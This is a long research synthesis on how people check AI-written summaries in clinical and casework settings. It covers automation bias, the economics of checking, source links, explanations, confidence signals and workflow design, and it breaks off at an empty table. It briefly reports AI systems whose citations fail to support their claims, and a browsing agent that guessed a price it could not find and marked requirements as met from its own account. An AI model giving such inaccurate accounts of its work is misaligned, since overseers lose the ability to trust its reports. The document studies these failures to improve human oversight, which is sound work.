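A reader who has checked fifty summaries and found nothing wrong will probably check the next one less carefully. In a 2005 visual search experiment modelled on baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Checking a summary for errors is a different task, but it also involves looking for something that is usually not there.

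*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

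The radiologists made these mistakes even though they could see the mammograms themselves. However, the experiment cannot show how much of the drop was due to the ten correct suggestions, because it had no group that saw errors from the start.

Planted errors in these studies were also more common than serious errors should be in a good system. They affected 22% of the drafts in the Biro study, half the cases for the physicians in Pakistan who received flawed advice, and 30% of the later mammograms. If vigilance falls as errors become rarer, reviewers in everyday use may miss an even larger share of errors than these studies suggest.

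Experience also leads reviewers to underestimate the error rate, because they don't count the errors they miss. In the Biro study, 22% of the drafts were flawed, but a doctor who caught a third of the flawed drafts would have seen errors in only about 7% of all drafts.

### When checking is worth the effort

A simple model shows why even a conscientious reader might stop checking as a system improves. Checking a summary is worthwhile when:

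(chance of an error) × (chance of catching it) × (loss if it gets through) > cost of checking

Suppose that a check takes five minutes of a doctor's time, worth $15, and catches a third of serious errors, as in the Biro study, and that a serious error costs $30,000 on average if nobody catches it. If 1% of summaries contain such an error, each check is worth 0.01 × 1/3 × $30,000, or $100, which is more than the $15 it costs. If the rate falls to 0.1%, each check is worth only $10, and the doctor should not check. The break-even error rate is 0.15%.

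| Summaries with a serious error | Value of a check | Worth $15? | Errors that get through per 100,000 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | Yes | 667 |
| 0.16% | $16 | Yes | 107 |
| 0.14% | $14 | No | 140 |
| 0.1% | $10 | No | 100 |

When the error rate falls from 0.16% to 0.14%, more errors get through because doctors stop checking. A larger improvement outweighs this effect, and far fewer errors get through at 0.1% than at 1%.

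The jump is bigger when reviewers are better at catching errors. If a check caught 80% of errors, the break-even rate would be about 0.06%. With 70 errors per 100,000 summaries, just above that rate, reviewers would check and 14 errors would get through, but with 60, just below it, they wouldn't check and all 60 would get through.

Giving up the checks can be reasonable. At an error rate of 0.14%, checking 100,000 summaries would cost $1.5 million and prevent about $1.4 million in losses. But checking takes the doctor's time, while most of the loss from an error falls on the patient. A doctor who gave the patient's loss only a tenth of its true weight would stop checking at any error rate below 1.5%. At a rate of 1%, that doctor would save $15 of time by skipping a check that would prevent an average of $100 in losses.

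Checking is even harder to justify when the error is an omission. A reviewer who only follows source links will almost never find a dye reaction that the summary left out, so that check is worth almost nothing, however serious the reaction would be. Reading the whole chart could reveal it, but that would take more than six hours and cost over $1,000 at the same rate. Even if the reviewer caught every error this way, the reading would be worth its cost only if nearly 4% of summaries contained a serious one.

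In the model, the chance of catching an error stays the same as errors become rarer. If doctors also become less vigilant, the value of checking drops faster than the error rate. Few doctors would make this calculation explicitly, but after enough checks that found nothing, they could reach much the same result by habit.

### People also ignore good advice

Access to a language model barely improved physicians' scores in an American trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 physicians had a median score of 76% with access and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. If physicians had simply accepted the model's answers, access should have improved their scores much more. Some may have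 rejected good answers, while others may have asked the model poor questions or not used it enough.

An article in Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on algorithm aversion found that people tend to distrust and override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. The effect was strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

Low use of AI is not always a sign of distrust, though. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health workers in New York used only 19.4% of the AI drafts available. But the AI drafted replies to every message, including many that nobody answered, and use rose from 12% to 20% after the hospital system improved the prompts. Some of the unused drafts were probably unnecessary or poor.

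*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* offers more direct evidence against wholesale copying. The trial tested whether a classifier could distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. The classifier did little better than chance, and the recorded diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly between the two groups. This suggests that the doctors did not adopt the AI's content in bulk. But a comparison of overall patterns could easily miss a single false allergy that one doctor had accepted.

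The same person can also over-rely on AI and under-use it. A doctor might reject a correct AI diagnosis because it conflicts with a first impression, then accept a wrong drug dose because it looks routine. Telling that doctor to trust AI less might prevent the second mistake but would make the first more likely. Wang and colleagues point out that more scepticism may not even reduce over-reliance, because their participants already preferred human reviews and the AI summaries still influenced them.

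## Do source links, explanations and confidence signals help people catch errors?

Source links, explanations of the AI's reasons and signals of how confident the system is are three common ways to help a reader decide which claims in an AI summary to doubt. Source links have the best results so far. In one small experiment, they raised the share of correct answers about unsupported content from 12.5% to 70%. But people seldom open links, and a link can make a claim seem more credible even when the linked page doesn't support it. The evidence for explanations and confidence signals is weaker. All three aids work best when they make checking a claim easy enough to be worth doing, given the risk of trusting it.

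### How a summary gets its links

A system can write a summary and then look for a passage to match each claim, or it can collect the passages first and write only from those. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) used the second method, which they call extract-then-abstract, to summarise the records of patients admitted to hospital with heart failure.

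The researchers began with a "bundle", a fixed list of the facts a doctor needs to treat heart failure, such as how strongly the heart pumps, which procedures the patient has had and which diuretics they take. For each patient, the system selected a few recent documents, including the latest discharge summary, outpatient note and heart ultrasound report. OpenAI's GPT-4o processed these one at a time and extracted any information about the items in the bundle. The system filed each extract under the type and date of its note, such as "ultrasound report, 4 March". GPT-4o then wrote the summary from these extracts, with instructions to point out contradictions between notes and cite the notes it used.

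Each fact has its label from the start, so the system never has to search for a passage that merely resembles a finished sentence. The model can still attach the wrong label in the last step because it writes the citations itself.

Eight physicians each answered 19 questions per patient about eight patients, using the chart alone for half the patients and the chart plus a summary for the others. They averaged 9.45 minutes per patient with a summary and 10.30 without, and got 86.7% of the answers right with a summary and 88.1% without. Neither difference was statistically significant. All eight still said they were likely to use such summaries, and seven expected to save time.

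When the physicians had a summary, they answered 69.5% of the questions from it alone, about as accurately as when they used the chart. But Verma and colleagues did not plant errors, so the pilot cannot show whether the references would have helped anyone catch one. The references were also awkward to use because they sat at the bottom of the summary and were not clickable. To check a claim, physicians had to scroll down and then find the right note in the hospital's record system. They suggested showing references when a reader hovers over a claim.

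In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) put an AI summary of a medical note beside the note itself. When a reader pointed at a phrase in the summary, the matching passage in the note lit up. Twenty people, most of them from a patient and family advisory council, answered questions about notes whose summaries contained real GPT-4 errors. They answered 70% correctly with the links and 12.5% without, and took 1.8 minutes per question instead of 2.9. When the summaries contained no errors, the links made a smaller difference to accuracy (90% against 75%), which could have been due to chance.

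This is the strongest result in favour of source links, but it came from conditions that favoured them. A typical note was about 300 words long, both texts were on screen, and the researchers wrote questions that forced readers to resolve a disagreement between the two texts. Checking a claim took one movement of the mouse. Under the earlier model of when to check, a link that cuts a check from thirty seconds to five makes checking worthwhile at a sixth of the error rate. The summaries in the Home Office's asylum pilot had no source references, so caseworkers had to search the record for each claim.

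The readers felt no more confident with the links than without them. Those without links apparently did not realise how often they were wrong, which suggests a hospital could not rely on its staff to ask for better links.

### Do people open them?

In most experiments, people generally don't open source links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults difficult yes-or-no questions and answers from a fictional chatbot. Each participant saw four answers with sources, and 189 participants never clicked a source. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or just under 10%.

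People may not check sources even when asked to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) told 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. For every chatbot, the students hovered over or clicked on references less than a quarter of the time, yet their satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) cites a Pew Research finding of an even lower rate in everyday web searches, where people clicked on a source inside Google's AI summary in 1% of visits.

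These rates may not apply to hospitals, because a doctor has more reason to check than a student or someone searching the web. Trials in hospitals could also overstate checking, since people may check more when they are being watched. When Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and asked them to think aloud, the rate of source clicking was 63.8%, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. A doctor working alone at night is in a situation closer to the online experiment.

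In the online experiment, when the chatbot was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. More careful people probably click more, which may explain some of that gap. Kim and colleagues also randomly assigned whether answers came with sources, and this comparison is more reliable. When the chatbot gave an answer without an explanation, adding sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 73%. Few other aids have done both. However, all the sources were real and mostly accurate.

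### Trust without support

Links can also make readers who never open them trust an answer more. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed search results to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Some saw AI answers with reference links, and others saw the same kind of answers without links. The links increased trust and willingness to share the answer as much when they were broken or made up as when they were valid.

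Ding and colleagues found a similar effect when 303 participants asked a chatbot anything they liked and rated how far they trusted each answer. Answers came with no citations, one or five, and the citations were either relevant or taken at random from other people's questions. Both kinds raised trust, but random citations raised it less. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

The two studies' results may differ because some wrong links are easier to spot than others. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, hovering over a citation showed its web address, so someone who had asked about the moon might have noticed a link to a recipe. A wrong link in a summary of a patient's chart would be harder to spot, because it would open a real note about the same patient.

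Participants who checked a citation trusted the answer less. Ding and colleagues see this as evidence that people monitor what they distrust. Checking may also have caused the distrust, particularly when the links were random. The first explanation would be more worrying for a hospital, because a doctor would have no reason to suspect a fluent fabrication and open the link.

### How often the link supports the claim

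Source links are less useful when the linked passage doesn't match the claim. In the experiment with medical notes, experts judged 129 of 159 links completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. AI research assistants that search the web and write reports with citations have done worse.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked whether the source links given by 14 models opened, led to a page on the right topic and supported the specific claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. With GPT-5.4, every link opened and 94% of the pages were relevant, but only 48% supported the claim. A hurried reader who checked only that the page was on the right topic would trust the claim more than it deserved.

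Onweller and colleagues found that sources supported fewer of a model's claims when it was allowed to use tools such as search more often. When the limit rose from two uses to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that models confuse facts when they combine many sources. If so, a summary of a long chart may need more checking than a summary of a short one, although the study covered only web pages.

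These support rates may be too low. An LLM judge scored the claims and counted any uncertain case as unsupported. The method also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including some it may not have been intended to cover. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Other benchmarks have produced quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

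Many flawed citations point to a paper that partly supports the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 citations to real papers that three Chinese models gave in answers to biomedical research questions. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. Readers can spot a wrong paper at a glance, but partial support often means the claim omits a caveat or overstates a result, and noticing that requires careful reading. A link saves readers from searching for the passage, but they still have to compare it with the claim.

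Some links are bad because large systems pass information between several AI agents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) compares this to a game of telephone and traces errors through three such systems. In the two with stronger models, the main problem was citation errors by the agent in charge of the others. The system with smaller models produced fabricated content at every stage.

Citations to sources that don't exist are a separate problem, and an easier one to solve. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a 2026 test on cardiology questions, no tool fabricated a reference in lists of up to ten, but 17% of ChatGPT-5's references were fabricated when the researchers asked for longer lists. A hospital system can prevent this by letting the model cite only notes on file and using ordinary software to check that each cited note exists. That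 check can't establish whether the note supports the sentence that cites it.

### What a link cannot show

If a claim is fabricated, its link will lead to a passage that doesn't support it, or the system will find no passage to link to. An omission, such as the missing dye reaction, has no link for a reader to check.

The heart failure system would probably have missed that reaction too, even if all its references were accurate. It read only a few recent notes, and a list of facts about heart failure might well have no entry for contrast dye.

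The physicians in that pilot seemed to understand this limit. They relied on the summary alone for 82.7% of questions about past heart procedures, but for only 27.6% of questions about whether the patient had a reason to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug. Verma and colleagues suggest that it is easier to confirm something a summary mentions than to trust that something is absent because the summary doesn't mention it. However, the question about ACE inhibitors was on a questionnaire the physicians were given. In ordinary work, they would have had to think of it themselves.

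A fixed list of headings can do some of that prompting. If a summary misses a reason to avoid ACE inhibitors but includes the line "reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors: none found", the reader has a claim to question and check. This works only for facts the designers expected to matter.

Linking from the source back to the summary can also help people catch omissions. In the design by Kambhamettu and colleagues, readers could hold down a key to highlight every passage in the note that the summary covered, so anything left unhighlighted was missing from the summary. This is practical for a 300-word note, but in a 95,000-word chart nearly everything would be unhighlighted, and the doctor would have to read nearly all of it.

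### Explanations

An explanation is more text from the system that wrote the summary. Readers who can test its reasons may find a mistake in them, but for everyone else the explanation mostly makes the conclusion more persuasive.

Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to agree with a chatbot whether it was right or wrong, but less so when the explanation for a wrong answer was inconsistent. When the chatbot gave reasons without sources, agreement with its right answers rose from 67% to 78%, and agreement with its wrong answers rose from 78% to 83%. Agreement with wrong answers was high because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. A few of the explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent,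 so readers could find the error with simple arithmetic. Participants agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that came with inconsistent explanations, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 early-stage innovations to reject. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendations, and some saw recommendations with written reasons. Evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to side with the AI, especially when it recommended rejection, and they made better decisions than those working alone. Adding written reasons made evaluators more likely to follow the AI but did not improve their decisions further. There were also signs that the reasons led evaluators to reject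 more of the promising but unconventional ideas.

Explanations can also lead people to neglect what only they know. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both saw each candidate's scores for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a personality fit score, which mattered more than either of the others. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this score. In every round, participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's.

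In the second half, participants agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw brief reasoning and 81.7% when they saw extensive reasoning. The extra score improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning. The smaller gains with reasoning may partly reflect a higher starting point, because reasoning had modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when the AI's judgement was better than the participants'. Even so, people who knew that the AI lacked the most important fact deferred to it more when they could read its reasoning. Similarly, a doctor who has just examined a patient knows things that the summary's author did not.

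In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues offer an explanation for the mixed results. In their 2026 experiment, 200 people classified prices with AI advice, and some also saw which features had influenced the advice. Participants who found the AI more transparent were less likely to change a correct answer to a wrong one. But they also trusted the AI's competence more and assigned it more of the responsibility, and both attitudes were associated with accepting more wrong advice.

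The best result for explanations comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis.

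| What the radiologists saw | AI's first diagnosis was right | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.)

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists spot the AI's mistakes, but their figures give only limited support for this. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with a bare diagnosis. They followed right advice more often with the reasoning, but the AI was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, which could account for much of the 7.2-point lead. The reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for the AI's accuracy, but it had no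 significant effect when the researchers kept only the cases in which the AI was equally right or wrong in every format.

The evidence against the ranked list is clearer, although it rests on only seven cases in which the AI's first choice was wrong. Radiologists may have treated the list as complete and stopped looking for other possibilities. A summary that lists a patient's "active problems" could have the same effect.

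The radiologists could also check each step of the reasoning against the scan. A source link that leads to a quotation is more useful than a paragraph of reasons for someone who reads a chart summary instead of the chart.

### Confidence signals

A confidence signal could make checking much faster by showing the reader which claims to check. If the system marked three of the twenty claims in the earlier example as doubtful, checking only those would take a minute and a half instead of ten minutes. This works only if most of the errors are in the marked claims.

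Whether confidence signals help people catch errors depends on calibration, the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. If a model gives 90% confidence to a hundred claims and only 70 are true, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that current models are overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A reader who followed their confidence signals would therefore spend too much time checking easy claims and too little checking hard ones.

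*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that models' internal confidence in their answers matched their accuracy much more closely than did the confidence of people who had read the models' standard explanations. On multiple-choice questions, people erred mainly by overestimating the models' accuracy. So a model's internal confidence can provide useful information about its reliability that its fluent prose doesn't convey.

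Confidence signals do not always have the intended effect. Li and Aral highlighted low-confidence passages of AI search answers in orange and, for some participants, also highlighted high-confidence passages in green. Both versions reduced trust, though the fall was smaller when green was included. Participants who saw highlighting also clicked less and spent less time evaluating the answers, while those who saw reference links clicked more and spent more time. The colours seem to have made people doubt the whole answer instead of directing them to the doubtful parts. However, less trust in an unreliable answer can be an improvement, and the experiment measured trust, not whether people caught errors.

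Other results are more favourable. Kim and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, some ways of expressing uncertainty improved reliance while others did not. In the second of the Pakistani trials described earlier, accuracy ratings helped physicians who had received flawed AI advice, and who could respond to a low rating by working through the case themselves. A doctor who sees a low-confidence claim in a chart summary also needs a link to the source passage so that she can check the claim quickly.

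Designers also have to decide what a confidence signal refers to. A model may assign high confidence to the statement that a note records an aspirin allergy, but the note may be wrong. A green mark beside "aspirin allergy" could then mean that the summary copied the note correctly, while the doctor takes it to mean that the patient is allergic.

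## How should the work be divided and ordered between the person and the AI?

Links and warnings help only if people use them, which depends partly on how a team arranges the work around the summary. In a trial of 70 clinicians, an AI that presented its assessment of a case beside the clinician's raised scores from 75% to between 82% and 85%. A team must decide how far the system should go towards a decision, whether the person or the AI should assess the case first, when to slow people down, and which cases or claims a person should review.

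### How far the system should go

A system can stop after retrieving passages, summarise them, or also recommend a decision. Each step saves the person work and adds a way to fail. Retrieved passages may be incomplete, but they keep the original wording. A summary can also fabricate or distort information, and a recommendation gives the reader a conclusion to anchor on.

Linda Onnasch and colleagues measured this trade-off in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments on automated tasks such as air traffic control. They ranked the systems in each experiment by how much they automated, based on which stages of the work were automated and how fully, and correlated that rank with how well people performed. While the automation worked, people performed better with more of it, with an average correlation of 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1. When it failed and people had to do the task themselves, they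 performed worse if more had been automated, with a correlation of −0.34.

The trade-off was sharpest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the correlation was 0.68 in normal use and −0.90 after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who still choose the action understand the situation better. For a synthesis system, the equivalent move is from summarising to recommending.

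This evidence has weaknesses. The figure of −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six experiments, because the others did not measure performance after a breakdown. Most of the 18 experiments used students, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments of this kind can predict performance in complex work. The failures were also complete breakdowns, after which people had to take over, whereas a summary that omits a dye reaction gives the reader no sign that anything is wrong. The meta-analysis is a reason to have the AI stop short of recommendations, but it does not show that summaries are safe.

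A sensible rule is for the AI to stop at the earliest stage that lets the person do the job in the time available. A doctor can read a 300-word note in full. If the relevant material is five short notes, a search that returns them in full may be enough, while a 95,000-word chart needs a summary. If the team also wants a recommendation, the system can hold it back until the person has recorded their own view.

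### Who judges first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested both orders. They gave American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, up to six written cases to work through in an hour. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and up to three next steps.

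In the second-opinion group, 43 doctors answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites, then pasted the case and their answers into a specially prompted version of GPT-4. The AI gave an analysis, then a table showing where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. The doctors could then revise their answers. In the first-opinion group, 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own and could ask for the comparison afterwards.

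Doctors averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The group that saw the AI second had averaged 75% beforehand using ordinary resources alone, so some of its improvement could have come from taking a second look at the case. The trial did not test that effect separately.

The AI alone scored 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results section. Neither group scored higher than the AI alone, so the trial found no complementarity, although the differences were not statistically significant.

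The overall gap between the two orders could also have been due to chance (3.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. This is probably because they anchored on the AI, which was usually right. That would be consistent with the other evidence on anchoring, including the shopping experiment in which a summary had more influence when people read it first. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so their trial cannot show in which order doctors would catch more of the AI's mistakes. Even when doctors saw the AI second, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases, though they rose in 36%.

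The AI also anchored on the doctors. It was instructed to analyse each case independently, but in the second-opinion group it was also given the doctor's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, and 3% when the AI went first. A second opinion copied from the first is of little use for catching errors. A simple remedy is to have the system finish its analysis before it receives the person's answer and compares the two.

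It is less clear how much of the gain came from the workflow itself. The earlier trial by Goh and colleagues used the same cases and found almost no benefit from an ordinary chatbot, but about a third of its participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the newer trial. The newer procedure also required every doctor to give the AI the whole case, so nobody could miss its advice by asking a poor question.

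The doctors in the trial could read each case in full before they answered, but a doctor with a 95,000-word chart has no informed view of the patient's history to commit to before she reads the summary. She can still write down the questions her decision depends on. If she is considering a scan with contrast dye, one question would be whether the patient has ever reacted to the dye. If the summary doesn't answer one of her questions, she will notice a gap that she would otherwise have had no reason to look for.

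### Deliberate friction

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting a quick judgement so that the person has to think. Clinicians used cognitive forcing before AI designers did, in checklists and in pauses before a final diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs in a study of 199 online participants. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, but it misidentified the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals. In the forcing designs, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, answer first and then update their answer, or wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. Others saw the suggestion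 and explanation immediately, or worked without AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers on meals where the AI was wrong, but people working alone still did much better on those meals. Accuracy across all meals hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of them, these figures imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%. Forcing seems to have made people reject some good advice along with the bad. That may be acceptable where following a wrong suggestion does more harm than ignoring a right one.

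Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex, and they tended to do worse on the AI's mistakes when using designs they trusted and liked more. However, the average differences in trust and liking between the forcing and simpler designs were small enough to be due to chance. A team that chose its interface by user ratings could still end up with one that helps users catch fewer errors.

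The benefit may also depend on the person. Forcing helped everyone find the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only people who enjoy effortful thinking (those with a high "need for cognition") got significantly better at the whole task of choosing both the ingredient and its replacement. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites evidence that such people also gain more from explanations that come without a recommendation.

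Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence on them. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles of language models in decisions, cites work suggesting that forcing can worsen automation bias, and mentions physicians who tire of alerts.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to summarising. In it, 214 participants reviewed AI drafts for five writing tasks, including analysing product reviews, reorganising meeting minutes and summarising a news article. Each draft came with the plan the AI had followed, and three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving a final judgement, one group had to say what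 the AI had assumed at one step of its plan, another had to say what would happen if the most important step changed or failed, and a third had to do both.

Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a design by its ratings. Asking both questions may have been no better than asking one, or even worse. For a chart summary, a single question such as "What did the system assume about how far back to look?" could lead a doctor to notice the two-year limit. If the question appeared on every summary, she would probably soon answer it without thinking, so it belongs only on summaries used for the riskiest decisions.

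### Where to spend attention

Nobody can check everything, so a team needs a rule for what a person should look at. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) developed one for yes-or-no judgements and tested it on fact-checking, using statements that annotators had written from Wikipedia and labelled true or false.

In this method, an AI gives each statement a well-calibrated probability, x, of being true. If the AI decides alone, it calls a statement true when x is above one half, and its chance of being right is the larger of x and 1 − x. The researchers measure V(x), the chance that a person is right after seeing the AI's probability. A statement should go to a person only if V(x) is higher than the AI's own chance of being right.

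To estimate V(x), they asked 1,501 people to judge 30 statements each with the help of GPT-4o's probabilities. Three points on the resulting curve show how the rule works:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI's chance of being right | Person's chance of being right after seeing it | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

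People did better than the AI when its probability that a statement was true was between 33% and 69%. Outside that range, they would have been right more often if they had followed the AI. They gave too much weight to their own opinions. For example, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was completely unsure.

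In a second experiment, Agarwal and colleagues tested the rule against the alternatives. People were right 68.9% of the time without the AI and 72.3% when they saw its probability for every statement. The AI alone would have scored 73.3%. Accuracy rose to 74.9% when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest with its probability shown. Hiding the probability made almost no difference (74.7%). Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases well, and very little from people and the AI working on the same case.

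Better AI leaves fewer cases for people to decide. With GPT-5.6 Sol and web search, the researchers predict that the best rule would send people 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. Accuracy would be 86.7%, barely above the 86.4% Sol scores alone. If people made the final decision on every statement after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These predictions assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024.

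Preparing a summary for a doctor involves many small yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a passage matters to the treatment decision or supports a claim. The AI could settle the clear ones and show the doctor the doubtful ones. A hospital cannot hand over the treatment decision itself just because the AI's confidence is high.

The fact-checking rule treats all mistakes as equally bad, which would be dangerous here. Suppose that reading a passage takes 30 seconds of a doctor's time, worth $1.50 at the rate used earlier, and that missing an important passage costs $30,000. If the doctor would recognise an important passage on reading it, the system should leave a passage out only when the chance that it matters is below 1 in 20,000. A team would need an enormous number of labelled passages to show that its system could estimate such small chances. It is safer to let the system discard only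 what ordinary software can confirm is redundant, such as exact duplicates, and to make everything else searchable.

Once a person is looking at the right material, the screen should help them find the errors in it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 technology company employees, who checked the work of a computer-using agent, an AI that operates a web browser to complete a task. Like a synthesis system, the agent gathers information out of the user's sight and returns a short answer.

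In the first study, participants used an existing interface that listed the agent's steps, with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Of the 12 completed attempts, ten gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it guessed, and only half of those participants noticed.

The second study compared three ways of presenting an agent's finished work. When the answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the ranking is tentative. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A sensible-looking list of the notes a system searched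 could reassure a doctor in the same way.

For the third study, the researchers built a new interface that combined the list of requirements and assumptions with links to the matching screenshots and text. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. But overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one. When participants wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants.

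Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed to the false confidence. The ticks were based on the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement it wrongly reported as met still got one. Participants also had trouble judging whether the agent had looked everywhere it should, and one said, "I can't really check that." A chart summary should therefore distinguish "searched all notes since 2010, none found" from "not searched", and neither line should have a green tick.

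A team that measured only speed and user confidence would have called the new interface a success. It would have needed to test people with planted errors, or cases with known answers, to learn that they were hardly any better at judging the agent's work.

### A workflow for a 50-page file

Suppose that a caseworker has half an hour to decide a disability benefit claim. The file is 50 pages long, or about 20,000 words, and would take 80 minutes to read. The caseworker and the system could divide the half hour like this:

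| Minutes | What the caseworker does | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
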